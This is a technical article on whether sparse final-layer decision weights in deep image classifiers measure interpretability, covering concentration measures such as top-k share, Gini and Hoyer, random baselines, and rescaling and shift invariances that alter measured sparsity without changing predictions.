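# Sparsity of classifier decision weights as a measure of interpretability in deep image networks

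## The last layer of an image classifier and the case for reading its weights

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which apply many simple numerical operations in sequence, using settings learned from labelled pictures. The last layer is usually a linear layer, which scores each class by multiplying each learned feature by a weight and adding the results. In some classifiers, a class's weights are sparse, meaning that a handful of them make up nearly all of the total weight and the rest are zero or close to it. Several groups treat this sparsity as a measure of interpretability, or how well a person can understand why the classifier chose a label.

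### From pixels to a score

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) divides a deep network into a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer". The extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image into a list of numbers called deep features. The decision layer then turns that list into one score per class.

The standard example in this literature is ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang et al., 2015). An image of 224 by 224 pixels passes through 49 convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of an earlier layer. The result is 2,048 feature maps, each a 7 by 7 grid of numbers that record how strongly the network detects one learned pattern at each place in the image. The network averages each grid into a single number, and the 2,048 averages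 form the feature vector f.

The averaging step goes back to *Network In Network* (2013), which used it to replace a stack of fully connected layers that tended to fit the training images too closely. In that design each feature map stood for a class, and the averages went straight into the final probabilities, so there were no decision weights to read. ResNet-50 has a learned linear layer in between. For each class c this layer stores 2,048 decision weights, written w_c, and one constant b_c, the bias. The score of class c is

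s_c = w_c · f + b_c

which means: multiply each feature by its weight for class c, add up the products, and add the bias. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_C))

where C is the number of classes. The exponentials make every value positive and the division makes them sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero before it averages, so none of its deep features is ever negative. A positive decision weight can therefore only raise a class's score, and a negative one can only lower it.

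The decision layer is easier to follow than any of the 49 layers before it, because every part of a score comes from one feature and one weight, or from the bias. People have long thought they can understand small linear models by looking at them. Wong and colleagues hope to combine that readability with the predictive power of learned features. But ResNet-50's decision layer uses 2,048 features to score 1,000 classes, so it has 2,048,000 decision weights, too many for a person to read.

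Most of the evidence on whether sparsity removes this obstacle comes from four image collections. The largest is ImageNet, a benchmark of object categories described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its 2012 edition has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) presents two smaller sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The fourth, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Annotators marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on them, such as the colour of a wing, so researchers can check whether a learned feature matches a property people have a name for. Caltech, which hosts the collection, warns that some of its pictures also appear in ImageNet, so a network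 that learned its features on ImageNet may have trained on some of the CUB test images.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that leads from sparse weights to interpretability runs roughly as follows.

1. The weights are concentrated: for each class, a few decision weights make up most of the total.
2. So few features decide the class.
3. A person can examine those features one by one.
4. So a person can understand the decision.

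Engineers can design a classifier so that each class depends on few features. Wong and colleagues refitted the decision layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet so that each class used about 20 deep features instead of 2,048, with a small loss of accuracy. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) went further and built classifiers that use an average of five features per class, drawn from a pool of 50.

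For the second step, Wong and colleagues point to the few coefficients and features that "dictate" the predictions of a sparse layer. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) contrast people, who recognise an object by several important visual features, with models, which may draw on tens or hundreds. Their classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts ("red wing", "hooked beak") and then scores the classes from those predictions. The concepts replace deep features as inputs to the decision layer, which otherwise works as before. Srivastava and colleagues argue that if each class has only a few nonzero weights, one can attribute a decision mainly to a few concepts.

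*CI-CBM* (2026), a study of concept bottleneck models that learn new classes over time, includes a version without the sparsity penalty. This dense model classified an example image correctly, but each of the top-ranked concepts added only a little to the class score. The remaining concepts together added more than the top-ranked ones, so a list of the top five would have explained very little of the decision.

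The third step needs tools because deep features have no labels. Wong and colleagues use LIME to find the image regions that matter most to a feature, on the images where that feature responds most strongly. They also use feature visualization, which synthesises an image that makes the feature respond as strongly as possible. How much work this takes depends on the number of distinct features across all classes, which can be high even when each class uses few. A thousand classes with 20 features each could still use all 2,048 features between them. *Take 5* therefore also reduces the total number of features. On CUB, five features for each of 200 classes leaves 1,000 nonzero weights over 50 features, where a dense ResNet-50 layer would have 409,600 weights over 2,048.

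*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to keep the pool of features small. If each class can have its own features, a feature may end up detecting the whole class, and the explanation becomes "this is a goldfinch because the goldfinch feature responded". With fewer features than classes, several classes have to share each feature, so the features tend to represent more general properties.

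*Take 5* argues that a person can understand a decision only if the features are interpretable and very few of them are used. Sparsity of the weights measures only the second of these necessary conditions. The argument also leaves open whether the two together are sufficient. Counting weights cannot settle that question because it is about people, but Wong and colleagues studied it with human annotators.

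### Why five features

The target of five features per class comes largely from a psychology paper, Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). *Take 5* cites this paper for the claim that humans can consider 7 ± 2 aspects at once. It treats that as an upper bound and aims for five, the low end of the range, so that everyone can follow the decision. *QPM* and a later model in the same line, *MonoQPM* (2026), repeat the reasoning, and *MonoQPM* describes the threshold as grounded in cognitive science. Srivastava and colleagues also settle on five, but their reason is that users can inspect five concepts without much effort.

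Miller's paper supports much less than this. It reviews two main kinds of experiment. In the first, people judged a single quantity, for example by naming which of several tones they had just heard. Listeners could keep about six pitches apart, or about five levels of loudness, and the average over many such tasks was 6.5 categories. In the second, people repeated a list from memory, and managed about nine binary digits or five unrelated words. Miller distinguished the two limits. The amount of information limits the judgments, while the number of "chunks", or familiar units, limits the memory. Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". No one in these experiments had to follow a decision that adds up weighted parts.

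The memory limit is the more relevant one, since following an explanation involves keeping several things in mind. But the limit is on the number of chunks, and people can make their chunks bigger. One experimenter trained himself to regroup binary digits into larger units until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. Similarly, "red wing" is probably one chunk to a birdwatcher, while a nameless feature that a person knows only from sample images may take up several. A reader who has the explanation on a page can also look at it again.

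Psychologists also disagree about the limit of working memory. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) describes a continuing dispute between estimates near four units and estimates near seven, partly over whether to count the mental operations a task requires along with the items. Five is a reasonable choice between these estimates, but the research does not establish it as the correct number.

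Other work on interpretable classifiers uses numbers much larger than five. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) runs its main comparison at about 30 concepts per class, and *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports an upper bound of 32 concepts from human studies. The sparse ImageNet layers of Wong and colleagues, at 20 to 30 features per class, would fail Miller's test as *Take 5* applies it. Five is probably best treated as a useful convention that lets researchers compare models at the same setting.

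### Explaining a class and explaining a prediction

One way to understand a classifier's decisions is to know which features count towards a class, such as "Doberman", in general. The decision weights show this because they are the same for every image, and the literature calls this a global explanation. In an example from *QPM*, the classifier represents Rottweilers and Dobermans by five features each, and only a feature on the head separates the two breeds. *CHiQPM* (2025) gives every class the same number of features to make such comparisons easy, and notes that they are easiest when two classes share all features but one. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) draws the weights as a diagram that links concepts to classes. In its ImageNet model, "modem" and "radio" share concepts related to ports, switches and antennas,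 while indicator lights count mainly towards "modem" and control knobs mainly towards "radio".

A person may instead want to know why the classifier gave a particular image its label, which calls for a local explanation. The weights alone are not enough for this, because a feature affects the score through its contribution, which is its value on the image multiplied by its weight. Suppose a class puts a weight of 0.9 on feature A and 0.3 on feature B. On an image where A has the value 0.1 and B has the value 2, A contributes 0.09 and B contributes 0.6, so B contributes more despite its smaller weight. Sparse weights do limit how many features can contribute to a class's score, since a feature with zero weight contributes nothing, but which of the remaining features matter varies from image to image.

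### Other things called sparse

Papers on interpretable classifiers also use "sparse" to describe feature activations. Decision weights are sparse when most entries in the weight matrix are zero, and those zeros are fixed after training. Activations are sparse when most features are zero on a given image, and the set of active features can change from image to image. *Clarity* (2026), which proposes a score for concept bottleneck models, measures activation sparsity, defined as the fraction of concepts that are inactive on each example.

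The pipeline of De Santis and colleagues uses both sparse activations and sparse weights. It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each image's feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. The pipeline uses these entries to choose the concepts for a concept bottleneck model. It then trains the model's decision layer with an elastic net, a penalty on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights that drives many of them to exactly zero.

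A classifier with very sparse decision weights can still depend on many weakly active concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on LF-CBM, an older concept bottleneck model that takes its concept names from a language model. The test kept only the strongest concept activations on each image. On CIFAR-100, with five weights per class in the decision layer, accuracy fell from 39.7% to 25.0%.

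Pruning removes weights throughout a network, usually to make the network smaller and faster, and it can leave a decision layer that is still far too large to read. If pruning removed 90% of ResNet-50's decision weights evenly across the classes, each class would keep about 205, ten times as many as in the sparse layer of Wong and colleagues. They considered applying pruning methods to the decision layer alone, but chose the elastic net because statisticians had already developed methods with optimality guarantees for sparse linear models. Their procedure leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so the 20 or so features that remain for each class still come from a network as dense as before.

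## How the concentration of weights is measured

The argument from sparse weights begins with the claim that a few of a class's decision weights make up most of the total. Researchers can measure this concentration in several ways. The measures sometimes differ on which of two classes is more concentrated, and some give fairly high values even for random weights.

### Top-k weight share and coverage number

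Take the decision weights of one class, ignore their signs and sort them from largest to smallest. Call the sorted values a_1, a_2 and so on up to a_d, where d is the number of features. The top-k weight share is the fraction of the total that the k largest weights hold:

S_k = (a_1 + … + a_k) / (a_1 + … + a_d)

The coverage number is the smallest k for which S_k reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. Neither measure includes the bias.

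Suppose a class has eight weights with absolute values 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 16. The largest weight holds 8 of the 16, so the top-1 share is 50%. The top two hold 75%, the top three 87.5% and the top four 93.75%. The 90% coverage number is therefore 4, and the 95% coverage number is 5.

Ignoring signs makes a weight of −4 count as much as a weight of 4. This is reasonable for measuring how many features can change the score, since negative weights change it too. Measuring only what counts in favour of a class would mean adding up the positive weights alone, which could give a quite different share.

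A classifier has one share per class, and the simplest summary is the plain mean over classes. Mean coverage is averaged the same way. An alternative is the pooled share, which divides the sum of all classes' top-k weights by the total weight of all classes and so gives more influence to classes with large weights. Suppose the top five weights make up 9 of a total of 10 in one class and 30 of 100 in another. The shares are 90% and 30%, so their mean is 60%, but the pooled share is 39/110, or about 35%. The plain mean is the better choice here because the argument is about each class separately. It can still hide a few classes with very spread-out weights, so the lowest shares are worth reporting too.

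### Counting the nonzero weights

The number of effective concepts, or NEC, ignores the sizes of the weights and counts how many are not zero. Srivastava and colleagues define it as the average count per class:

NEC = (1/C) × (number of nonzero entries in the whole weight matrix)

where C is the number of classes. They introduced it because earlier concept bottleneck models limited their explanations in two incompatible ways. Some had a small pool of concepts and a dense decision layer, while others had a large pool and a sparse layer. NEC puts both on one scale, and Srivastava and colleagues also use it to limit information leakage, meaning class information that a concept's value carries beyond what its name means.

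Layers with the same NEC can be very different, however. LM4CV, an earlier model with a dense decision layer, reaches an NEC of 5 only by having five concepts in total, which all 200 bird species in CUB must share. Srivastava and colleagues measured its accuracy with those five concepts at 3.6%. Their own model, with an average of five concepts per species chosen from a larger pool, reached 60.4% on the same underlying network.

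NEC is also an average. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number of nonzero weights per class for models trained to an NEC of 5 on CUB and on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. Most classes had around five, but a small number had more. When there are few classes, limiting NEC also tightly limits the total number of concepts a model can use. De Santis and colleagues point out that an NEC of 5 with three classes allows at most 15 concepts. That may be too few for a varied class, such as ImageNet's pineapples, which appear both peeled and growing in fields. They propose a different measure, NCC, which counts contributions on each image.

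The more basic weakness is that a count treats a tiny weight the same as a huge one. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider counting unsuitable for most practical purposes, and completely inappropriate when the data are noisy. An ordinary ResNet-50 layer has an NEC of about 2,048 however unequal its weights are, because training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. Counting only the weights above a small threshold makes the result depend on the threshold. NEC works best for layers trained or pruned to contain exact zeros. Srivastava and colleagues do both: they train a series of layers with different penalty strengths, take the one whose NEC is closest to the target, and delete its smallest weights until the NEC matches the target.

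### Measures that use every weight

Three other measures use the size of every weight and require neither a k nor a threshold. In the formulas below, w denotes the weights of one class and N denotes their number, including zeros.

The participation ratio is

(Σ|w|)² / Σw²

The square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, equals m when m weights are equal and the rest are zero, so it can be read as an effective number of weights. For the eight weights above, the sum is 16 and the sum of squares is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 86. The ratio is 256/86, or about 2.98, so the five nonzero weights are about as concentrated as three equal ones.

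The Hoyer measure rescales the same information to run from 0, when all weights are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero:

(√N − Σ|w| / √Σw²) / (√N − 1)

For the example, this is (2.83 − 1.73) / 1.83, or about 0.60. The fraction Σ|w| / √Σw² is the square root of the participation ratio, so the two measures give the same ranking for vectors of the same length.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the absolute weights from smallest to largest and call them b_1 to b_N. The index is

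1 − 2 × Σ (b_k / Σ|w|) × (N − k + ½) / N

where the first sum runs over k from 1 to N. In the example, the smallest nonzero weights sit at positions 4 and 5, and the products b_k × (N − k + ½) are 4.5, 3.5, 5, 6 and 4. They add up to 23, so the index is 1 − 2 × 23 / (16 × 8), or about 0.64. The index also has a graphical meaning. If one plots the share of total weight held by the smallest 10%, 20%, 30% of weights and so on, the Gini index is twice the area between that curve and the straight line that equal weights would produce.

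### Where the measures disagree

The table compares the example (A) with two other sets of eight weights that also add up to 16. B is (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) and C is (9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 50% | 25% | 56% |
| Top-2 share | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Top-4 share | 94% | 100% | 75% |
| 90% coverage number | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 95% coverage number | 5 | 4 | 8 |
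| Nonzero weights | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Participation ratio | 2.98 | 4.00 | 2.91 |
| Hoyer | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Gini | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

C is the most concentrated of the three by top-1 share, participation ratio and Hoyer, but the least concentrated by Gini, nonzero count and both coverage numbers. It has one dominant weight and a long tail of small ones, and the tail affects some measures more than others. The participation ratio and Hoyer square the weights, so the small ones have almost no effect. The order of A and B also depends on the measure, since B has fewer nonzero weights but A has more of its total in its largest one or two.

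Even the top-k share can rank two classes differently depending on k. C has a larger share than A at k = 1 but a smaller one at k = 2, because their curves of S_k against k cross. If two classes have the same number of weights and one's curve is at least as high as the other's at every k, none of these measures will rank the lower curve as more concentrated, so disagreements arise only when the curves cross. A paper that reports the share at several values of k is therefore much more informative than one that reports a single value.

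### What a good measure should do

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, four of which come from work on the distribution of wealth. The top-k share is not among the fifteen, but it is easy to check against the same criteria. In the table, a lower count or participation ratio means greater sparsity.

| Criterion | Nonzero count | Top-k share, fixed k | Participation ratio | Hoyer | Gini |
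|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving weight from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | not always | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every absolute weight lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning: a second copy of all the weights changes nothing | no | no | no | no | yes |
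| Bill Gates: enlarging one weight that is already very large raises sparsity | no | yes, below 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies: adding a zero raises sparsity | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Gini is the only one of the fifteen measures that meets all six criteria, and Hoyer fails only Cloning. Hurley and Rickard recommend Gini for this reason, though they concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications. The top-k share fails Robin Hood because transfers within the top k don't change it. For example, changing A's first two weights from 8 and 4 to 7 and 5 leaves the top-2 share at 75%.

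Two entries in the table differ from Hurley and Rickard's paper. They count the zeros, which passes Babies because adding a zero raises the count. The table instead counts the nonzero weights, which fails because an added zero leaves that number unchanged. The table also lists the participation ratio as passing Rising Tide. Hurley and Rickard concluded that √Σw² / Σ|w|, whose inverse square is the participation ratio, fails it, but this appears to be an algebra error. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each of the weights 1, 3 and 5 raises the participation ratio from 2.31 to 2.46, so sparsity falls, as Rising Tide requires. They also prove that Hoyer passes, and Hoyer depends on the same ratio when the number of weights is fixed.

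Some of these criteria are less desirable for measuring interpretability, because a person who has to examine the features behind a class cares how many there are. Cloning requires a measure to give the same score to a class with ten important features out of 100 and a class with five out of 50, although the first takes twice as much work to examine. Babies requires sparsity to rise when the network gains features that have zero weight for the class, although this does not make the class any easier to understand.

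The Gini index and the Hoyer measure depend on the total number of features, enough to reverse a comparison between real classifiers. When m of N weights are equal and the rest are zero, the Gini index is 1 − m/N. The sparse ImageNet layer of Wong and colleagues uses about 20 of 2,048 features per class, while the models of Norrenbrock and colleagues use 5 of 50. If the nonzero weights were all equal, Gini would be 0.99 for the 20-feature classes and 0.90 for the 5-feature classes, and Hoyer would be 0.92 and 0.80. By both measures, the 20-feature classes would be sparser, even though they use four times as many features. The participation ratio and the coverage number would give the opposite ranking, as would a reader.

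Gini and Hoyer are more useful than the participation ratio for comparing the shape of the weight distribution in networks of different widths. Hurley and Rickard drew larger and larger sets of numbers from one distribution and found that Gini, Hoyer and a third measure, kurtosis, each settled on a stable value, while the other twelve measures they tested did not. The participation ratio of random weights grows in proportion to their number, so it would be about four times as large for a layer with 2,048 features as for one with 512, even if both sets of weights followed the same distribution.

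### What chance alone gives

Random weights are never all equal, so the largest always account for more than their proportional share of the total, by an amount that depends on the distribution.

Start with Gaussian weights, which follow a bell curve centred on zero, and set their standard deviation to 1. Let t be the cutoff that a fraction p of the weights exceed in absolute value. Apart from a constant factor, the total weight beyond the cutoff is the integral of x exp(−x²/2) from t to infinity, which equals exp(−t²/2). The total weight overall is the same integral from zero, which equals 1. So the top fraction p of the weights carries a share of

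exp(−t²/2)

For the top 10%, t is 1.645 and the share is about 26%.

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. With a suitable choice of scale, the absolute values have the density exp(−x), so the fraction beyond t is p = exp(−t). The weight beyond t is the integral of x exp(−x) from t to infinity, which is (1 + t) exp(−t), and the total is again 1. Substituting t = −ln p gives a share of

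p (1 − ln p)

which is about 33% for the top 10%.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for every other measure. These are approximate values for a class with 2,048 weights.

| Measure | Equal weights | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 share | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Top-20 share | 1.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Top-10% share | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| 95% coverage number | 1,946 | 1,530 | 1,435 |
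| Participation ratio | 2,048 | 1,304 | 1,024 |
| Hoyer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

A Gini index of 0.5 doesn't show that a few features dominate, because Laplace-distributed weights also reach it. A top-5 share of 30% would be extraordinary in a class with 2,048 weights, but with a pool of only 50 features, the top five are the top 10%, and random weights would give them a share of about 30%.

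Sparse layers need a baseline too, because a class with 20 nonzero weights has a top-20 share of 100% by construction. Its top-5 share could still be informative, but if the 20 weights were random draws from a Gaussian or Laplace distribution, the top five would hold between half and three-fifths of the total. A top-5 share of 55% would therefore add nothing to the count of nonzero weights.

Some evidence suggests that the Laplace baseline is the more realistic one for trained layers. Siddhartha (2022), in *An interpretation of the final fully connected layer*, argues that the weights of each class should follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose positive and negative sides fall off at different rates. The paper fits this shape to three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-152 and the transformer Swin, and plots the results for the classes tricycle, web site and whiptail. In each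 case, the fitted line follows a large part of the weights. However, the plots cover only three classes, the fit is a regression on the logarithms of the positive weights, and the paper does not compare it with a Gaussian or any other alternative. If the distribution is centred on zero, the asymmetry would also raise the top shares slightly above those in the table. It seems safest to quote both baselines and to treat a share between them as unremarkable.

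Researchers can also build a baseline from the network itself. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), a study of networks trained on modular arithmetic, compares the Gini index of the learned weights with that of randomly initialised weights, fixed random features and the learned weights after shuffling. Shuffling lowered the index to the random level because the study measures concentration across frequencies, which depends on the order of the weights. Shuffling the weights within one class of an image classifier would change none of the measures in this section, since they all ignore order. Shuffling across the whole matrix, however, would show whether individual classes are more concentrated than random samples of the layer's weights.

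### What published figures report

Published figures for the share of total absolute decision weight held by the top k weights are hard to find for image classifiers. Most papers report the number or percentage of nonzero weights, and the percentage depends heavily on how many concepts or other features the classifier has. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which introduced LF-CBM, keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class and reports this as 0.7% to 15% of all weights, depending on the number of concepts. At 30 weights per class, those percentages correspond to roughly 4,300 and 200 concepts, although a person has the same number of weights to read in both cases.

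*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision layer that allows only non-negative values and treats them as uncertain. The paper measures sparsity as the fraction of weights above 0.00001. On ImageNet it reports 0.0024 at an accuracy of 75.7%, or about five weights per class if the layer takes 2,048 features as input. An appendix reports "1-sparsity" without defining it separately. The ImageNet value there is 0.04, about 17 times the 0.0024 figure, so the two probably do not describe the same layer in the same way. For CIFAR-100 the appendix gives 0.97 for an ordinary dense layer, 0.23 for a layer based on non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.12 for the new layer.

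None of these figures is a top-k share. A fixed threshold also fails Hurley and Rickard's Scaling criterion, since dividing every weight by 1,000 and multiplying every feature by 1,000 leaves all scores unchanged but can push many weights below the threshold. Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower number means greater sparsity. For Hu and colleagues, a lower number means a sparser layer, and Srivastava and colleagues likewise describe 0.2% as high sparsity, while the Hoyer and Gini measures rise as weights become more concentrated.

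The closest published measure to the top-k share is probably "energy coverage @10" in *SCoCCA* (2026), which presents a method for breaking image representations down into concepts. This measure squares the coefficients that rebuild a representation from its concepts, multiplies each square by the squared length of its concept vector, and gives the fraction of the total held by the top ten. These coefficients reconstruct a representation, so they are not the weights of a class. Squaring also makes the values look more concentrated. In example A, the top two weights hold 75% of the absolute total but 93% of the squared total. For random weights, squaring raises the share of the top 10% from 26% to 44% for Gaussian weights and from 33% to 60% for Laplace weights.

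*FaCT* (2025) reports a kind of coverage number for ImageNet, the number of concepts needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions on an image. Unlike the coverage number of a class's weights, it depends on the image and excludes negative contributions. Its level is also lower than the 95% used by De Santis and colleagues. The level alone changes the number, since example A needs three weights to reach 80% and five to reach 95%.

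*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) applies the Gini index to saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel mattered to a prediction. A high value means that the classifier relied on a small part of the picture. It does not measure how sparse the decision weights are, because a classifier could rely on a small part of the picture with thousands of active weights, or on the whole picture with only five.

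## Why the same classifier can have concentrated or spread-out weights

Concentration measures are computed from the decision weights, but many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same predictions. A researcher can rescale the features, shift the weights of all classes together or rotate the feature axes, and each change can greatly alter the top-k weight share while leaving every probability the same. These effects follow from the formulas for the class score and softmax, so the small examples below are calculated rather than measured.

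### Rescaling a feature

A feature affects a score only through the product of its value and its weight. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of two features, which gives a top-1 share of 50%. Dividing feature 1 by 9 on every image and multiplying its weight by 9 changes the weights to (9, 1) and raises the top-1 share to 90%, but leaves every score the same.

A larger factor would push the share arbitrarily close to 100%. Conversely, multiplying each feature by the size of its weight and dividing the weight by the same number makes all of a class's nonzero weights equal in size. Hurley and Rickard's Scaling criterion doesn't rule out these changes, because it covers only the case where every weight is multiplied by the same factor. Rescaling doesn't change the number of nonzero weights, since zero times anything is still zero.

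The same freedom exists inside the network. When a unit is followed by a ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, reduces this freedom. But for a single unit, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, which has no obvious connection with how much the feature matters to a class.

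The usual remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each feature's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. Wong and colleagues do this before they fit their sparse layers. For an existing layer, multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives the same result. If both features in the example start with a standard deviation of 0.9, their adjusted weights are both 0.9. After the change, feature 1 has a weight of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its adjusted weight is still 0.9 and the share is 50% both times.

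Standardising makes the share independent of the features' units, but it also makes rare features look unimportant. Suppose one feature has the value 10 on every image of a single class out of 1,000 and 0 elsewhere, while another has the value 10 on half of all images, including that class. With weights of 1, each adds 10 to the class's score on its own images. But their standard deviations are about 0.32 and 5, so the adjusted weights differ by a factor of 16 and the top-1 share rises from 50% to 94%. Standardising also subtracts the mean, which makes a feature negative whenever it is below average, so a positive weight can lower a score.

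### Adding the same weights to every class

Adding the same vector v to every class's weights does not change the probabilities that softmax produces. Every score changes by v · f, where f is the feature vector, so every exponential in the softmax formula is multiplied by exp(v · f), and this factor cancels. The weights are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data can determine the probabilities but not the weights behind them. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, note that estimating the weights requires a further constraint.

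Suppose a classifier with four features and two classes has weights A = (4, 4, 1, 0) and B = (4, 4, 0, 1). Features 1 and 2 hold 8 of the 9 units of weight in each class, a top-2 share of 89%. But they contribute equally to both scores and cannot affect the choice between A and B, so examining them would reveal nothing about how the classifier decides. Subtracting (4, 4, 0, 0) from both classes leaves every decision unchanged and gives weights of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). All the weight is now on features 3 and 4, the only ones that separate the classes.

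A shift can also make a sparse layer dense without changing its predictions. For example, adding 0.1 to every weight does this to a layer with 20 nonzero weights per class. Counting nonzero weights is therefore no more reliable here than measuring shares.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a similar result for heat maps that divide a class score among the regions of an image. One can add any map at all to the maps of every class, which may change the explanation completely, and the prediction stays the same. They solve this by subtracting one class's map from another's. The same works for weights: A − B is (0, 0, 1, −1) in both versions of the example. Nothing is lost by looking only at differences, because they determine the probabilities:

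p_c = 1 / (exp(s_1 − s_c) + … + exp(s_C − s_c))

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) takes the same approach, measuring how much each concept adds to the margin between two chosen classes. The drawback is that there is a lot to read, because a thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, and the difference between two classes with five features each can involve ten features.

Comparing each class with the average of the competing classes takes less computation. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers this as one baseline for heat maps, along with another that gives the most influence to the strongest competing class. The average may be very unlike the class that the network confuses with the right answer. But the strongest competing class varies from image to image, so comparing against it does not give one fixed set of weights per class.

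### Letting a penalty choose

A penalty on the weights can also determine the shift, because the shift changes the penalty but not the softmax output. Friedman and colleagues show that, for each feature, the shift that minimises the penalty lies between the mean and the median of the feature's weights across the classes. Ridge, which penalises squared weights, gives the mean. The lasso, which penalises absolute weights, gives a median, and the elastic net gives a value between them.

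The choice can matter a great deal. If we add a third class, C = (0, 0, 0, 0), to the example, features 1 and 2 now separate A and B from C. The table gives the weights of class A in four versions of the same classifier.

| Constraint | Weights of A | Top-1 share | Top-2 share | Heaviest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's weights are zero | (4, 4, 1, 0) | 44% | 89% | 1 and 2 |
| B's weights are zero | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 50% | 100% | 3 and 4 |
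| Each feature's mean weight is zero (ridge) | (1.33, 1.33, 0.67, −0.33) | 36% | 73% | 1 and 2 |
| Each feature's median weight is zero (lasso) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 3 |

The traditional constraint sets one class's weights to zero. *Revisiting Incremental Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms with Applications to Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses it for a softmax that decides how to combine several models. The weakness of this constraint is that the weights then describe differences from an arbitrary reference class. The lasso version is the sparsest, but it gives C the weights (−4, −4, 0, 0), so a person who reads only A's weights will miss the two features that separate A from C.

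The problem is smaller in very sparse layers. With 20 of 2,048 features per class, the average feature has a nonzero weight in only about 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its median weight is already zero, so the lasso does not shift its weights. With few classes, the lasso may not single out one set of weights for the same classifier. In the two-class example, its penalty is the same for A = (0, 0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 0, 0, 1) as for A = (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) and B = (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5), although A's top-1 share is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

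An ordinary dense layer should end up near the ridge version. For a single image, the gradient of the standard training loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − y_c) f, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the class weights. Weight decay gradually shrinks the average left over from random initialization.

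The penalty also determines how features with the same information divide the weight. Friedman and colleagues explain that if k features are identical, ridge gives each of them 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. The lasso has no unique solution for identical features, and when features are very similar but not identical, it tends to keep one and drop the others. Four copies of a feature could therefore produce a top-1 share of 25% or 100% with the same score. The squared part of the elastic net favours spreading weight across similar features, and Wong and colleagues note that it makes highly correlated features receive nonzero weights together.

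### Rotating the features

Rotating the weight vector w and the feature vector f by the same angle doesn't change the score w · f. But a 45° rotation changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the top-1 share from 100% to 50%.

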